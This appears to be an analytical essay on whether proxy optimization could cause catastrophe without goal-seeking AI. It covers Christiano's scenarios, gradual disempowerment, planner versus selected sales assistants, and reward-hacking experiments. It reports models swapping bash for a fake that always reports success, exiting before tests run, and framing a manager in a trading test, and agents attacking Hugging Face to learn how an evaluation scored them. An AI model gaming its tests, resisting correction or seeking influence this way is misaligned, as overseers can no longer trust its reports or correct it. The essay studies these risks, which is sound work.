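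User controls are even cheaper. *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media* (Piccardi, 2025) describes tools that let people choose the principles behind their feeds, and says Bluesky and X are moving in this direction. These controls respect people's different values and let users act on considered preferences that their clicks don't reveal, but they help only those who use them. Milli and colleagues found that choosing posts by stated preference reduced angry and hostile content but might reinforce echo chambers, so a user-designed feed may be calmer but more one-sided.

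### What one company can afford

Whether a company can adopt a remedy alone depends on how much business it loses and for how long. As with pauses in training, a one-off loss does far less damage than slower growth that continues for years. If two companies split a market equally and a remedy keeps one company's quarterly sales growth one percentage point below the other's, its share falls from 50% to about 40% after ten years.

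| Remedy | Main cost to the company | Can it act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on best-of-n selection | Checking a sample of answers | Yes |
| Private behavioural tests that can block a launch | Staff time and occasional delays | Yes, if delays are short |
| Moving hostile posts down a feed | Small changes in use, in either direction | Probably |
| Dropping daily use or retention as a target | Possibly slower growth for years | Only if users value the result enough to stay |
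| Strict time limits | Users who move to other apps | Rarely |

The first three remedies are cheap enough that competition is a poor excuse for not adopting them. Still, platforms may resist alternative feeds that threaten their business model, according to Jason Burton, who worked on another experiment with such feeds (University of Copenhagen, *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*).

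For the last two, companies need some assurance that their rivals will do the same. A law or a settlement like Meta's can provide it. Meta's settlement tightens its limits if other platforms accept similar ones. Competitors could also agree among themselves, but competition authorities may object if rivals jointly make their products less attractive.

An agreement works best when each company can check that the others are keeping it. Anyone with a teenager's account can see whether an app locks at midnight. An agreement about training would need auditors with access to the reward signals and their weights, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has stopped training its chatbot on return visits.

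## Could proxy optimization end in catastrophe if no model wants anything?

People can fix a bad proxy only if they notice the problem and have the power to change the score. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes a future in which people gradually lose the ability to do either. The scenario in Part I of the essay requires only AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, while Part II covers systems that seek influence.

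His example is a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote can't use trial and error, because the result that matters is whether society is better or worse years later. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps the persuader more.

Christiano expects the same imbalance throughout society. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police would make people feel safe by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. In this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", people would keep getting richer for a while and might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

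The argument has four premises:

1. AI comes to run most important activity.
2. AI serves measurable goals much better than unmeasured ones.
3. People don't notice the gap in time, or they can't close it.
4. What they lose is vital, and they can't get it back.

A catastrophe needs all four. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 24%.

### How much does AI run?

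In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke reads the story as assuming that AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy. For example, AI systems might eventually make all the decisions in law enforcement.

The world of 2026 is far from this. Algorithms choose much of what people see on social media, but people still run courts, ministries and companies. Even in AI research, which AI companies have strong reasons to automate, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could do all the work.

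The number of firms using AI is weak evidence about this premise, because a firm counts as a user whether it drafts emails with a chatbot or lets software set its prices and choose its staff. It would be more useful to know what stops working when someone switches a system off. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, users went back to the previous version and carried on, but a city whose police, hospitals and tax office all depended on one model could not do that.

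But influence could shift before AI formally runs anything. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use language models, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win on efficiency but their output reflects human values poorly, important work could drift away from those values even while a person still signs off on it.

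### Why single out what people can measure?

People could end up worse off even if AI gets better at unmeasured goals. Suppose persuaders become 20% more effective each year and advisers who help voters think become 5% more effective. After 20 years, the persuaders are about 38 times as effective as they were and the advisers about 2.7 times. A voter then gets better advice than before but is much easier to manipulate.

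Some critics see no reason to focus on measurability, because deep learning has also been weak at learning about causes and at working with small datasets, and one could tell a story in which either weakness leads to decline. One answer is that progress in AI should shrink those weaknesses, whereas a more capable system optimizing the wrong score may do more damage.

Tobias Baumann, commenting on Christiano's essay, pointed out that people and organizations already chase what is easy to measure. He thought a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works, which favours goals with quick, clear feedback. He agreed that AI doesn't have to work this way. Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, suggested that human values might be a complicated combination of measurable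 goals, in which case good enough proxies could represent them.

Language models have since strengthened Baumann's point. Bob can ask one for the best arguments for and against Alice without anyone first defining a score for good political advice. But developers still need scores to train the model and to choose which version to release. GPT-4o became more flattering at that stage, regardless of what its users asked for.

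### Would people notice and correct it?

An early objection to Part I was that nobody could see the pattern, even though machine learning was already widespread. By contrast, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked in the discussion of the essay whether it simply described current events, because institutions had been neglecting what they couldn't measure even before machine learning.

Both reactions are possible because Part I predicts that a familiar problem will slowly get worse, and nobody has a baseline to compare against. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that recommendation algorithms make people's views more extreme so that their clicks are easier to predict. If true, that would be an early sign of the problem getting worse, but Guess and colleagues ran experiments and detected no such effect on political hostility.

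Christiano expects people to fix the early problems by improving proxies and adding restrictions, much as Dantzig did with his diet. Christiano thinks this will stop working once the systems are too complex for people to understand. People would then have to find fixes by trial and error too, and they would need a measurable goal to tell which fixes worked.

Clarke's example of a misleading score comes from CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and judge officers. Citing a podcast, he reports that recorded crime in New York was down 80% one year, while officers said in interviews that the real drop was about 40%. If the records had once been complete, they now contained only a third of actual crimes. The deception was discovered because officers could talk about it. Clarke worries that an AI system interfering with its own measurements would be harder to catch.

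He also lists five reasons why a society might keep using bad proxies after some people have recognized the problem.

| Obstacle to correction | Clarke's illustration | Must an AI model have aims of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Police departments keep cheap but biased prediction software because their chiefs need to meet crime targets | No |
| Lobbying | Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019 | No, its owners' interests are enough |
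| Honest disagreement | People can't agree whether capitalism is good in the long run | No |
| Dependence | A society that learned electricity was harmful in the long run could hardly give it up | No |
| Opposition from AI systems | A system protects people better if they don't file complaints, or undermines the leaders of a reform movement | Not for the first, probably for the second |

The obstacles that would exist even if no model had aims could delay a correction for decades, but it is less clear that they could prevent one forever. Dependence on the machines comes closest to doing so, because people who no longer train doctors or lawyers would lose the skills needed to replace the machines. But they could retrain over a generation if nothing stopped them.

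Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. Māori tribes traded land for guns, partly because tribes with guns devastated those without them. Trade made them richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848, the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Later, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. So competition can lead a people to give up its future through trades that are each sensible. But the British wanted the land and fought to keep it, so the case is weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control to systems that want nothing.

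In the same discussion, Carl Shulman doubted that a society could stay in this middle state for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as manipulation for clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he expected them to go on to lose nearly all control. Another commenter replied that slightly misaligned systems might also go wrong when asked to fix the problem, unless people could check their solutions.

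Shulman is probably right that better tools would help, but companies have been slow to use tools they already had. Facebook, for example, took years to stop rewarding angry reactions, though this required no new technology.

### Two large failures

The mortgage crisis of 2008 shows how far a proxy failure can spread before people correct it. The economists Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig studied American subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. Lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, who saw some facts about each borrower, such as a credit score, but not everything the lender could find out. Over time, lenders set interest rates using only the facts that investors saw. The borrowers who received loans became riskier than earlier borrowers who had looked the same on paper.

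Suppose half the borrowers with a certain credit score have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, while the other half have insecure jobs and a 25% chance. If lenders check jobs and reject the second group, a statistical model learns that this score means a 5% risk. Once lenders stop checking, the true risk is 15%, although nobody's score has changed. Rajan, Seru and Vig found the same kind of error in a model fitted when lenders sold few loans. It later predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

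Rating agencies gave top grades to many securities built from such mortgages, and banks around the world bought them. The statistical models had no aims, but they contributed to global harm. Other causes included falling house prices, heavy borrowing by banks, and rating agencies being paid by the firms whose products they rated. The errors became obvious when people stopped paying their mortgages, and governments could step in because they did not depend on the ratings.

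In Myanmar, the harm was much worse for its victims, but the algorithm's role is disputed. In 2017, the army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators concluded in 2018 that people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Amnesty International later argued that Facebook's engagement ranking had amplified that hatred. The company admitted it had done too little to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

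Facebook's ranking by engagement may have spread hateful posts further in Myanmar than a chronological feed would have, without any model wanting anyone hurt. But the army also ran its own propaganda accounts, and the state had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook existed, so nobody can determine how many people would have lived if the feed had been different. Because soldiers carried out the killing, the case supports the claim that a proxy can make human violence worse, but gives little support to the claim that a proxy could destroy humanity by itself.

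### Living well without control, or living worse?

Christiano's readers disagree about how the scenario in Part I would end. Clarke lists four possibilities, from slow extinction to worthwhile lives assisted by AI systems whose proxies capture much of what people value. In the milder versions, people live well but no longer decide where civilization is going, while in the harsher ones life gets steadily worse, for example because people spend it in addictive but unrewarding virtual worlds.

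Clarke thinks Christiano had a mild version in mind. The world in that version is better than today's, but human values are only one force among many, and people get to use perhaps 1% of the resources humanity could otherwise have reached in space. If the value of the future is proportional to those resources, people have lost 99% of it. Someone who cares mainly about those alive today might consider this a fairly good outcome.

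As this debate defines catastrophe, a permanent loss of control can count as one even if people live comfortably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes people who remain numerous and prosperous while losing meaningful influence. It counts their disempowerment as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. A partial loss is harder to classify, particularly since nobody controls civilization very precisely now.

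If life gets steadily worse, the decline becomes a catastrophe only when it kills everyone or leaves people unable to recover. This would clearly be bad, even without a theory about the resources of space. But people whose lives are getting worse have a strong reason to resist, so this scenario needs a better explanation of why they fail. Comfortable people are more likely to lose control without resisting, but it is also easier to doubt that they have lost anything vital.

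### What Christiano thinks would kill people

Shulman complained that readers of *What failure looks like* would miss that its scenarios end with AI systems in control of military force. Christiano agreed about Part II but didn't consider robot armies a short-term concern in Part I. He thought that if developers rewarded systems for actions whose predicted results look acceptable to people on video, the systems would probably really avoid killing anyone, even as society went off course in ways too complicated for a viewer to spot.

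Christiano wrote that learned optimizers are the only reason people should worry about their AI killing everyone. These are models that training can produce and that optimize for objectives nobody chose. Shulman reminded him that he had earlier argued that a system could also get good videos by tampering with the camera. Christiano answered that most ways of tampering involve stages that a weaker AI could recognize and penalize, so he expected tampering to happen late.

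He also expected the period described in Part I to be short, because AI would be advancing so fast by then that a takeover by robots might follow within about a year. In a later remark quoted in the discussion, he called misaligned power-seeking the main way the problem becomes permanent.

Christiano's position therefore gives limited support to the idea of a catastrophe without optimizing models. Part I explains how people could lose control to systems that merely score well, but he relies mainly on power-seeking systems to explain why people couldn't regain control.

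### What researchers thought in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance about Part I and four other scenarios. In August 2020, 75 of them replied. They were told to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or most of its potential, and to estimate how likely each scenario was to have been the cause.

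The median estimates for the five scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%. The other four were a takeover by a single superintelligent system, the scenario in Part II of Christiano's essay, war and deliberate misuse. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%.

Although these medians are close, respondents disagreed strongly. At least one respondent gave each scenario a probability of 70% or more, while 89% gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

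The figures are also shares of the total risk, not forecasts of how likely each scenario is. A researcher who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and gave Part I 12% of that, would put the overall risk from Part I at 1.2%. The survey described Part I as permanently losing "some" influence over the future, which could include fairly mild outcomes. Its organizers advised readers to treat the results cautiously, partly because the scenarios overlapped. Respondents answered before ChatGPT existed, so their estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

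### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a related argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It depends less on what people can measure and more on whether institutions still need people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
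2. Employers replace workers, so most people lose their wages and their part in economic decisions.
3. Governments no longer depend on citizens' work, and so have less reason to serve them.
4. AI produces most culture. Ideas that stop people from working or surviving used to put their followers at a disadvantage, but this check weakens once machines do the work.
5. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, until people can no longer reverse them.

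Proxy optimization could end in catastrophe even if no AI system seeks power. Economic growth and tax revenue have been tolerable proxies for human welfare partly because both required healthy, educated workers. Suppose a government spends $100 on schooling and later collects an extra $150 in tax because the worker earns more. The schooling pays for itself. If machines do most of the work and the extra tax falls to $15, the government loses $85 for every $100 it spends. A government that cared only about its budget would then close schools, although its goal had not changed. This is an extremal Goodhart effect, because tax revenue no longer tracks welfare under the new conditions.

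### Who would lose power?

The critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some would still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied machines could push their wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. Wealthy humans would also decide which cultural products sell.

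The essay therefore predicts that power will end up with a small group of owners, executives and officials. It argues that so few people, with honest AI advisers, seem unlikely to lose control too, which was also Shulman's reply to Critch's production web. Its guess is that everyone losing power after developers have solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

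The possibility that a small group might keep control is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose it, but little comfort to anyone outside that group. If a few hundred people ruled forever, humanity would still control its future in a narrow sense, but nearly everyone would have lost any say in it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues, much as Shulman did, that moderately misaligned AI may not stay that way. Millions of fast AIs would be researching alignment while people slowly lost influence. They would either make steady progress or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is a different danger from gradual disempowerment. Because the process is gradual, people could also study it as it happened and respond with better information than they have now.

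The essay then presents the most convincing version of the threat it can. About 20 leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs. They sell products that subtly flatter users and play down long-term risks, because users prefer such products. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, while those who insist on truthful AI use less of it and fall behind. The essay describes this version as more convincing than expected. Here the users' own preferences are the proxy, and companies select against the honest AI that could have warned users of the risks.

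In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a researcher who co-wrote the disempowerment paper argued that people with perfectly loyal AI representatives might still fail to cooperate. If several local governments were in an arms race and each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might race to make threats that they couldn't take back. A side with a weaker diplomat might also reject a complicated deal for fear of losing power later. The researcher was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

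Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but none that slows it down. Jedlička thinks people would interpret what was happening, organize and fight over it, so the process could reverse or suddenly change direction. He does not promise a good outcome, and thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause major upheaval.

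A simple calculation shows when such opposition would be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose it starts at 1, and each year competition removes 5% of what remains. Without opposition, about 0.08 is left after 50 years. If people also win back, each year, 5% of all the influence they have lost, it settles at 0.5. If they win back only 1%, it settles at about 0.17.

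But people need influence to win influence back. Suppose the share of lost influence they recover each year is proportional to the influence they still have, so that with half their influence they recover at half the full rate. If the full rate is 10%, influence again settles at 0.5. If it is below 5%, influence falls towards zero, even though people never stop resisting. Nobody has measured how fast competition would remove influence or how fast people could recover it.

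## What does an optimizing model add to the danger?

People trying to win back lost influence would have to overcome competition, habit and vested interests. If the AI systems also planned ahead, they might oppose these efforts and work out how to stop them.

### Two sales assistants

Suppose a shop can put either of two AI sales assistants on its website. The *selected assistant* is an optimized artifact. The shop tries several versions on customers, keeps whichever brings in the most revenue, makes small changes to it and tests again. The *planner* is an optimizing model. Before each message, it predicts how possible actions would affect revenue and chooses the one with the highest predicted revenue. Either could end up misleading customers.

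The planner can search much faster than the shop can. To learn whether a change to the selected assistant works, the shop has to try it on customers. If 5% of visitors normally buy something, the shop needs about 31,000 visitors per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%. With 2,000 visitors a day, one comparison takes a month. The planner can compare a hundred sales pitches before it answers a single customer, although it will tend to pick pitches whose effect it overestimates. Language models can also search by attempting a task repeatedly and reflecting on the results. In 2024, *Honesty to Subterfuge* reported that GPT-4o could game tasks after such reflection, without further training.

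The planner also copes better with situations that the shop never tested. Suppose selection has given the other assistant a habit of warning that stock is running low. If the shop starts selling software downloads, that assistant may announce that only three copies are left, and customers will know this is false. The planner can drop the warning and falsely claim that the price will rise at midnight instead. The shop therefore learns less about the planner from testing it on the old products, because its behaviour depends on what works in the new situation.

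Planning also helps a model exploit flaws in a measure. Suppose the shop counts revenue when customers place orders and never subtracts refunds. The selected assistant benefits from this mistake only if some version happens to encourage orders that customers later return. The planner could read the accounting rules, see that returns don't reduce the revenue counted, and advise every customer to order five sizes.

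In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained models on coding tasks with flawed tests, which they varied so that no single trick would work on all of them. The open model GPT-OSS-120b learned to replace bash, the program that ran the test commands, with a dummy that always reported success. The model often wrote "let's cheat" and then reasoned at length about how to do it, so training and the model's own search both contributed to the cheating.

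The assistants would also respond differently to correction. If the shop starts subtracting refunds, the selected assistant does nothing to resist the change, and further testing should remove the bad habit. The planner might predict that the change will reduce revenue, and so discourage customers from reporting problems. Whether it does depends on how far ahead it plans, because a planner that considers only the current conversation has no reason to protect next month's score.

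People can resist efforts to correct the assistant, whichever one the shop uses. Sales managers on commission may defend a misleading assistant, and customers who rely on its advice may not want it to change. Companies can resist changes for years, as Facebook did over its engagement ranking. But managers and customers disagree among themselves, and courts can question them. A planner could also resist the specific change people are trying to make, without anyone noticing.

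Finally, a planner can coordinate actions over time. For example, a shop's assistant could gain a customer's trust, learn when they get paid, persuade them to save their card details, talk them out of using other shops, and then raise prices. If each step appeared by chance in one version of the assistant out of 100, and each raised revenue on its own, testing could find them one at a time, after about 100 versions each. But if revenue rises only once all five are in place, testing has to find them together, and only one version out of 10 billion would have all five. A planner can work out the whole sequence in advance. The shop's managers could too, but then at least some people would know about the scheme.

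### A model that recommends an agent

A company can end up with a planner without trying to build one. In the essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a developer has a model that predicts text, has no goals and keeps no memories between questions. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

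To give this answer, the model only has to infer that existing models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas automatically might produce more paperclips. It doesn't need a hidden motive. The developer reads the program and decides not to run it.

The essay then considers other possible outcomes. The program might have crashed. Or one copy of the model might have noticed that the copies were badly coordinated and started giving them information about each other. A well-organized group of programs could then have shut down the rest and kept improving itself. The essay describes this as evolution around the model rather than inside it, because the model's parameters would not have changed.

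The shop could end up with a planner in the same way. If a manager asks a passive model how to raise revenue, a good answer may be to set up an agent that controls prices and emails customers.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, because this makes dangerous options available, and that agents are the most convenient way to use those options. In the comments, the writer adds that a dog is also an agent, but that this alone doesn't make it dangerous.

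One reader summarized the essay as claiming that agency is independent of optimization power, and the writer called this summary reasonable. Another commenter said the claim was clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. The writer replied that working out the steps of a plan is a different skill from carrying them out or wanting to. The commenter objected that an agent has to keep thinking while it acts, so planning and acting can't be separated so neatly. For example, a sales assistant has to change its approach when a customer gives an unexpected answer.

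The writer answered that the model in the story does produce its actions one at a time, in response to what has happened so far. This exchange depends on Demski's distinction between choosing among candidates and steering events as they unfold. In *Selection vs Control*, he warned that almost any discussion of agency and optimization that ignored this distinction would be confused.

The critic has the stronger argument about independence, since a search is much more powerful when it can act and observe. But a narrower version of the essay's claim still holds. The part of a system that supplies the intelligence need not be an agent, because a crude program can repeatedly query it for the next action and carry out the answers.

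Another commenter doubted that highly optimized results are usually dangerous, since a measurement of a piece of wood can be accurate to the atom and still be just a number. The writer agreed that the number is safe, but thought this was only because the question allows such a narrow range of answers. Asking for a machine or a program that makes the measurement leaves much more room for a dangerous solution.

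The essay also concedes that its story is "entirely about agents" in a sense, because the programs around the model would probably amount to an agent before they could threaten humanity. It predicts that AI systems would kill people through agents, whatever the systems were like at first. So the essay supports the claim that a catastrophe could begin without an optimizing model, but not that the whole catastrophe could happen without an optimizing system.

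The essay also concedes that the developer's decision not to run the code was easy because nothing was trying to change the developer's mind. That is an advantage of passive models, but it only helps people who read what a model proposes before running it. A commenter pointed out that programmers were already building tools to run commands written by GPT-3. Companies now sell agents that routinely run the code they write.

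### Does hard selection produce planners?

If selecting hard for revenue tends to turn habits into planning, the two risks merge. The best argument that it does is that planning generalizes better than habit. Suppose a shop sells 20 kinds of product to 20 kinds of customer, who raise 20 kinds of objection, making 8,000 possible situations. If training consists of 8,000 conversations spread randomly across them, about 37% of the situations never come up. An assistant that learned a separate habit for each situation would have none for those, but a planner could predict the customer's reactions and look for a good reply. Selection would therefore favour planning, especially when the work is varied.

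But habits can be combined, so 60 of them cover all 8,000 situations if a good reply just joins a suitable line about the product, one for the customer and one for the objection. Habits also take less computation than a search before every message. Training may also produce them more easily, because a single useful habit raises the score immediately, while a partly developed planner may not raise it at all.

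Neither evolution nor chess networks settle the question. Evolution produced humans, who plan, and according to the 2022 essay, human societies now change too fast for evolution to control. But most species survive with far less planning. Some chess networks learned to look ahead, though a habit sometimes overrides what they find by doing so.

Yudelson and Ivanov cite a more worrying prediction by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. In the main route to disaster she describes, intense reinforcement learning gives powerful models the wrong goals and a strong drive to pursue them.

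The risks can also merge even if training never turns habits into planning. The shop may buy both assistants, compare their revenue and keep the one that plans. AI companies also have a commercial reason to put models inside software that lets them plan and act. If neither training nor customers favoured planners, advanced AI might remain a collection of tools, which is one of the possibilities in *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*.

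### What models learn from flawed rewards

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model games its reward in reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) attributes it purely to incentives and a flawed proxy, and distinguishes it from scheming, which requires deliberate deception. In its experiments, models that could properly solve maths problems switched to easier exploits. This doesn't show that they had learned to pursue reward in general. To find out what else models learn from such training, researchers test them in situations where they were never rewarded for misbehaving.

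In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass the tests only by cheating, for example by ending the program before they ran. The system prompt described the available tricks.

Another test resembles the sales example. The model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager breaks the rules. It can then fabricate a violation. A planner with the goal of raising revenue might fabricate one because a larger role would let it make more trades, even though training never rewarded it for framing anyone.

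Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), used an earlier version of the same test. They trained four open models on harder coding problems with three planted loopholes. In some runs, the researchers described the loopholes in a prompt but told the model not to use them. In others, they taught the model about the loopholes beforehand with about 70,000 invented documents.

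Yudelson and Ivanov let their models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, discover the loopholes during training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used some of the same coding tasks to train a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20b. They also trained versions of it to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, before exposing them to the flawed tasks.

| Experiment | Reward hacking | Misbehaviour in other situations |
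|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | Almost 100% by the end in runs that learned it | Combined score of 0.25 to 0.36, higher than in runs that never learned to cheat |
| Golechha and colleagues | Learned in most runs with a prompt, but neither GPT-OSS model learned it from documents alone | Framed a colleague in 0 to 71% of trials, depending on the run |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Frequent, with partial spread to new tasks | Close to zero |
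| Khursheed and colleagues | Rose from 3% to 38% on one coding test | Extreme misbehaviour close to zero, with slightly more harmful actions in one test |

The 71% comes from a single run of Olmo 7B, a small model that learned about the loopholes from both documents and a prompt. In the same run, the model gave misaligned answers to only 4.4% of a standard set of open questions. With the same combination of documents and prompt, GPT-OSS-120b misbehaved less after learning to cheat than before. The reward-hacking models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) scored 0% on the paper's main test of misalignment, though they misbehaved in some other ways.

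A model's associations with cheating may matter as much as the cheating itself. When Jose and Stastny told a model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. They then tried to teach the same idea before training, using about 56,000 invented documents. The resulting models described reward hacking favourably, yet misbehaved even more after training, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55.

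This explanation is still uncertain. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite, telling a model that cheating was evil while continuing to reward it. If cheating spreads because a model associates it with being bad, calling it evil should have made the spread worse, but the model's behaviour in other situations hardly changed.

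Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. The models often tried the first trick they thought of and gave up if it failed, whereas a model with a general drive for reward should have looked for weaknesses wherever it could earn a score. In one maze task, a model could have found the file that set its reward. It seldom looked, but it gamed the task successfully when it did.

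Other results support this view. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded GPT-OSS-20b for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% on new requests of this kind, but the rate barely changed for requests presented as a story or starting with "Hypothetically". The versions with rules learned the same behaviour and often explained the rules away in their written reasoning, in one case by calling a homemade blade "just a small weapon".

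Even when misbehaviour spreads widely, the model may not be a planner. Llama might frame the manager in the trading test because training strengthened a tendency, learned from stories, to act like a villain, and not to gain influence. To tell these apart, researchers could change the test so that framing the manager would reduce the AI's influence. A model seeking influence should then stop, while one imitating a villain might continue.

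The four experiments in the table used open models, and most of the training involved software. Jose and Stastny trained for only 24 steps, and Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that longer training might have produced a more general drive for reward. Leading companies train larger models for much longer, on more varied work. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an evaluation scored them. Khursheed and colleagues note that the agents had recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. The case is borderline because the agents may have been pursuing a score, or carrying a habit of inspecting tests into a new setting.

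### When would the process be enough?

An optimization process can't learn to cause human extinction by trial and error, because extinction happens only once. It also can't easily find a long scheme whose early steps bring no reward. But it could cause a catastrophe as a by-product if each step toward it were rewarded. In Critch's story, for example, each factory that uses up a little more oxygen makes a profit.

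The process alone would suffice only if the damage also became permanent before people stopped it. They might notice too late, or the firms and users who benefit might block reform until recovery was no longer possible. Reformers would have some advantage because the AI systems would not adapt to defeat them, so a country could try a remedy, see whether it worked and share the results with others. That advantage would shrink if people could no longer understand the results, as in Christiano's scenario.

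Catastrophe would require an optimizing model if people could eventually reverse any harm that no AI system was actively working to preserve, or if every route to catastrophe required a long plan that no group of people would carry out. Both claims are hard to prove. People have reversed many harmful policies, but they have never depended on machines for nearly everything. And some groups might plan to seize permanent power themselves and use passive AI systems to do it.

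The 2022 essay describes a route between these two. The catastrophe eventually requires an optimizing system, but nobody has to train a model to optimize, because ordinary programs can turn a passive model's answers into plans and actions. A shop that wanted to avoid creating a planner would therefore need to check which programs are connected to its sales assistant, what they can access and when they stop.
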